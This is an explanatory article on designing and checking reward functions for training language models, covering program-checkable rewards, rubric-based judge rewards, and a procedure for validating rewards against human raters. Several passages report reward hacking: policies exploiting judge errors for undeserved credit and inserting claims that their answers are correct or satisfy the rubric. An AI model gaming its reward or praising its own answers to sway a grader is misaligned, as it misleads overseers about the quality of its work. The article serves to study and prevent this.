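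Defenders of ratings can reply that someone still has to judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being honest or supportive enough, with the same risk of inattention and bias. People also have to agree on the standards, which means asking them what they want. In OpenAI's case, people who had tried the model and disliked its behaviour gave the warning before release. Ghafouri and colleagues don't propose abandoning ratings, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

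This is a good argument for collecting ratings, but a weaker one for training a model to maximise them. A developer who treats ratings as evidence can discount a thumbs-up for an answer that endorsed a false claim, because there is a known reason people might like such an answer. If ratings are the target, that thumbs-up is correct by definition, so the developer has no grounds for discounting it.

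## When is a simple reward function enough, and how can one check it?

A simple reward function can be enough when people want something that a program can check, such as the right number, code that passes its tests or an answer in a required format. If the question is 7 × 8, a program can check that the answer is 56, and there is no need to ask raters which answer they prefer. Many tasks are only partly checkable in this way. In a medical answer, for example, a program can check the dose but not whether a frightened patient would understand the explanation.

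### Rewards that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a striking success with this kind of reward. DeepSeek's researchers used GRPO to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For mathematics problems, the accuracy part depended on whether the final answer, which the model had to write inside a box, matched the known solution. For programming problems, software ran the model's code on a set of tests. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between special tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

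The researchers trained on simple rules for thousands of steps. They avoided reward models for these problems because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. The finished DeepSeek-R1 did learn from reward models on general questions, including one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. But the researchers used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking.

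A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that a reward function is good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards.

Hugging Face's documentation includes simplified versions of both parts. The format function returns 1.0 if an answer has the right tags and 0.0 if it doesn't. In the documentation's test of this function, both answers have correct arithmetic, but only the first has the tags, so the first scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.0. A tagged answer with the wrong sum would also score 1.0, which is why the accuracy part is necessary.

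The format function also wrongly scores an answer with perfect tags 0.0 if its reasoning runs over two lines, because the function's search pattern can't match across a line break. The printed test misses this because both of its answers fit on one line. The ready-made format function in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* accepts line breaks.

### When a correct answer scores zero

The accuracy function in the same documentation takes the text from the box and gives 1.0 only if it matches the reference solution character for character.

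| Reference | Answer in the box | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `2` | `2` | 1.0 |
| `1/2` | `1/2` | 1.0 |
| `1/2` | `0.5` | 0.0 |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | 0.0 |

The third answer is correct but written differently. The last is identical to the reference, in LaTeX typesetting notation, but still scores zero. The function reads the box only up to the first closing brace, so it extracts `\frac{1` and compares that with the full fraction.

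Errors like these can train the policy against correct answers. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and GRPO draws eight answers, of which four give 0.5, one gives 1/2 and three are wrong. Only the answer with 1/2 is rewarded, so it has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven each have −0.38. The update therefore discourages the four correct decimals as much as the three wrong answers.

Hugging Face's ready-made accuracy function avoids this by parsing both expressions as mathematics and checking whether they are equal. It compares them as text only if it can't parse them. Another training library, retrain, offers both methods, with exact matching as the default. Its documentation, *Reward Functions*, gives 1/2 and 0.5 as an example that the mathematical check handles. An equality check can also accept answers it should reject, such as 2/4 in place of 1/2 when the question asks for a fraction in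 its lowest terms.

Wrongly accepting an answer is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the policy can learn to exploit the mistake. For example, if the only test of an addition program is 2 + 2, a program that always returns 4 will pass.

A correct answer can also be unpleasant to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded only for its final answer and its use of tags. Its reasoning was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people found the result more readable. A simple reward function can therefore also capture a matter of taste, if it can be measured by a count like this one.

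Most aspects of good reasoning are harder to count. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a right-or-wrong reward ignores how the model reached its answer. It describes one experiment where combining program checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

### Rubrics for partly checkable tasks

When a program can't judge an answer, a rubric can split the judgement into smaller ones. Experts list what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a judge model checks whether the answer meets each criterion. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians.

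Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a policy. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

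One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the dose, which is an essential criterion, scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives only the correct dose scores 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. A developer who considers a wrong dose unacceptable has to make that criterion a condition for earning any reward, because a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a wrong dose by meeting other criteria.

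In the version that worked best overall, the judge model reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench prompts in this way and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge model without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge model with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
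| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from a good reference answer. A model wrote most of the paper's rubrics this way, so its main results aren't a test of criteria written by people. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies, so some of the improvement may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly.

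### Do judge models apply rubrics as experts do?

The best judge models seem to come close to matching human graders. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models' macro-F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which the researchers say is within the range of agreement between people on HealthBench.

As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, macro-F1 gives equal weight to a judge's performance on criteria that are met and on those that aren't. If 90% of criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 47 out of 100.

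The wording of the criteria matters too. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a judge using narrow yes-or-no questions with an existing method based on general principles. It measured each one's agreement with six health experts by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.787 with the yes-or-no questions and 0.431 with the general principles. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, after weighting. The disagreements were mostly about vaguer qualities, namely completeness, specificity and clarity.

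All these figures measure how well a judge applies an existing rubric, but experts can disagree about what belongs in the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers used each rubric to rank the same AI-written notes. In the first four experiments, the typical correlation between two clinicians' rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.47 to 0.57. A value of 0.5 means that two rankings put about three-quarters of all pairs in the same order. One expert's rubric therefore predicts what another expert would want better than chance, but far from perfectly.

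### What training does to a fixed rubric

Rubrics don't prevent reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

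Not all of the starting 39% should count as hacking, because a judge's random errors also produce some new credit. The rise from 39% is better evidence of hacking. With the weaker judge, the policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

In most cases of wrong credit, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed a claim that wasn't in the answer, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. Policies can also learn to praise their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers containing claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric had a mean score of 0.83. When a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims, the mean fell to 0.42. Stricter instructions might lower other answers' scores too, so the claims may not explain the whole drop.

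One remedy is to remove a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the policy to specialise in a few easy criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But removing criteria can't help with mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Adding criteria during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) write new rubric criteria as the policy changes. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric checks only whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant chemical fact therefore scores as well as one that adds a useful fact.

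For each prompt, the method draws eight answers from the current policy and eight from an earlier one. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in pairs, finds differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones for that update.

Rezaei and colleagues also show why missing criteria matter. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the update that the full list would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the one that the rubric produces, then

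$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le S \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

where $S$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a criterion that people care about lowers this limit on the error. The result doesn't guarantee that a criterion proposed by o3-mini is one of those.

The table compares the starting model with policies trained on human-written rubrics, with and without new criteria. The first three result columns show win rates. The last shows accuracy on difficult science questions, using separate policies trained on expert rubrics.

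| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus new criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Rezaei and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone. The largest gain, on AlpacaEval, shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after correcting for length. The human-written rubrics alone raised the win rate by 16.4 points before that correction and not at all after it, so apparently much of what the policy learned from them was to write more. The new criteria improved every measure in the table, which supports the idea that fixed lists miss things. But language models proposed the criteria and judged the win rates, and nobody asked human raters whether they cared about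 the additions.

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), programs check length, format and whether code passes unit tests, while a judge model compares two answers on criteria written for that pair. The researchers selected their general guidelines for writing these criteria by testing them on about 2,000 comparisons labelled by people.

### A checking procedure

A developer can check a reward in much the same way whether it comes from a hand-written function, a fitted reward model or a judge model with a rubric.

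1. Write down which answer in each pair should win before running the function. This would have caught the missing minus sign in TRL's quick start.

2. Draw the answers from the policy, using the prompts and settings planned for training. Put answers to the same prompt in pairs.

3. Ask several raters to compare each pair independently, without seeing the scores or one another's choices. They should resemble the people who will use the policy.

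4. Measure how often the function agrees with each rater, take the average, and compare it with how often the raters agree with one another on the same pairs. If the function agrees with raters 70% of the time, that is good when they agree with one another 73% of the time and poor when they agree 95% of the time. *PanCanBench* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a judge model that grades answers about pancreatic cancer, with two oncology fellows marking the same 424 criteria. The function's agreement with the raters' majority vote isn't a fair substitute, because a majority is usually easier to predict than one person.

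5. Add answers built to exploit the function, and report them separately because they aren't a random sample. For a mathematics check, these could include correct answers in unusual notation and several boxed guesses in one answer. For a judge model, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests what to try by listing excess length, flattery and claims to be correct among the known biases. Benchmarks described in *RubricArmor* (2026) use answers to impossible tasks, where any confident solution must be wrong.

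6. Repeat the check with fresh answers as training proceeds. GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud's three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria when it graded the starting policy's answers, which gave little warning of what happened later.

If the developer changes the function after seeing the results, the next check needs new pairs.

Frequent checks with raters are expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign for rubrics that doesn't require them. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, collects its answers, and measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the scores given by the frontier models peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.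 The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it depends on the same rubric and can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

### How many comparisons does the check need?

Suppose the function agrees with raters on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen comparisons. The usual 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an observed agreement of 70%, this gives:

| Comparisons | Margin of error | Plausible range |
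| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | ±40 points | 30% to 100% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 61% to 79% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 67% to 73% |

The first row is only a rough guide, because five comparisons can't produce exactly 70% and the formula gives an impossible upper limit of 110%. An exact calculation for four agreements out of five gives a range from 28% to over 99%, so the function could be worse than a coin toss or almost perfect.

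A hundred comparisons are enough to show that a reward function that agrees with raters 70% of the time does better than chance, but too few to show whether it matches raters who agree with one another 73% of the time. If the two rates came from separate samples, each sample would need about 1,700 comparisons to bring the margin of error on their difference down to three points. Measuring both rates on the same pairs of answers usually reduces that number, while taking many pairs from a few prompts increases it.

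### What can a good result miss?

Mahmoud and colleagues describe a reward that passed one kind of check and failed another. Their stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the frontier models on 92% of criteria, and training on its scores led to much less undeserved credit. Frontier models preferred the trained policy's final answers when they compared them using the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers when they compared them without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a judge could apply it faithfully and still favour worse answers. A developer should therefore ask raters which answer they prefer overall, as well as whether each answer meets each criterion.

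A reward function can agree closely with raters on whole answers and still make rare mistakes that training then makes common, or set scores too far apart or too close together. The margins of error account only for chance in which examples were sampled. They don't show whether other raters would choose differently, or whether the raters and the function both missed the same false claim, which someone can find only by checking the facts.
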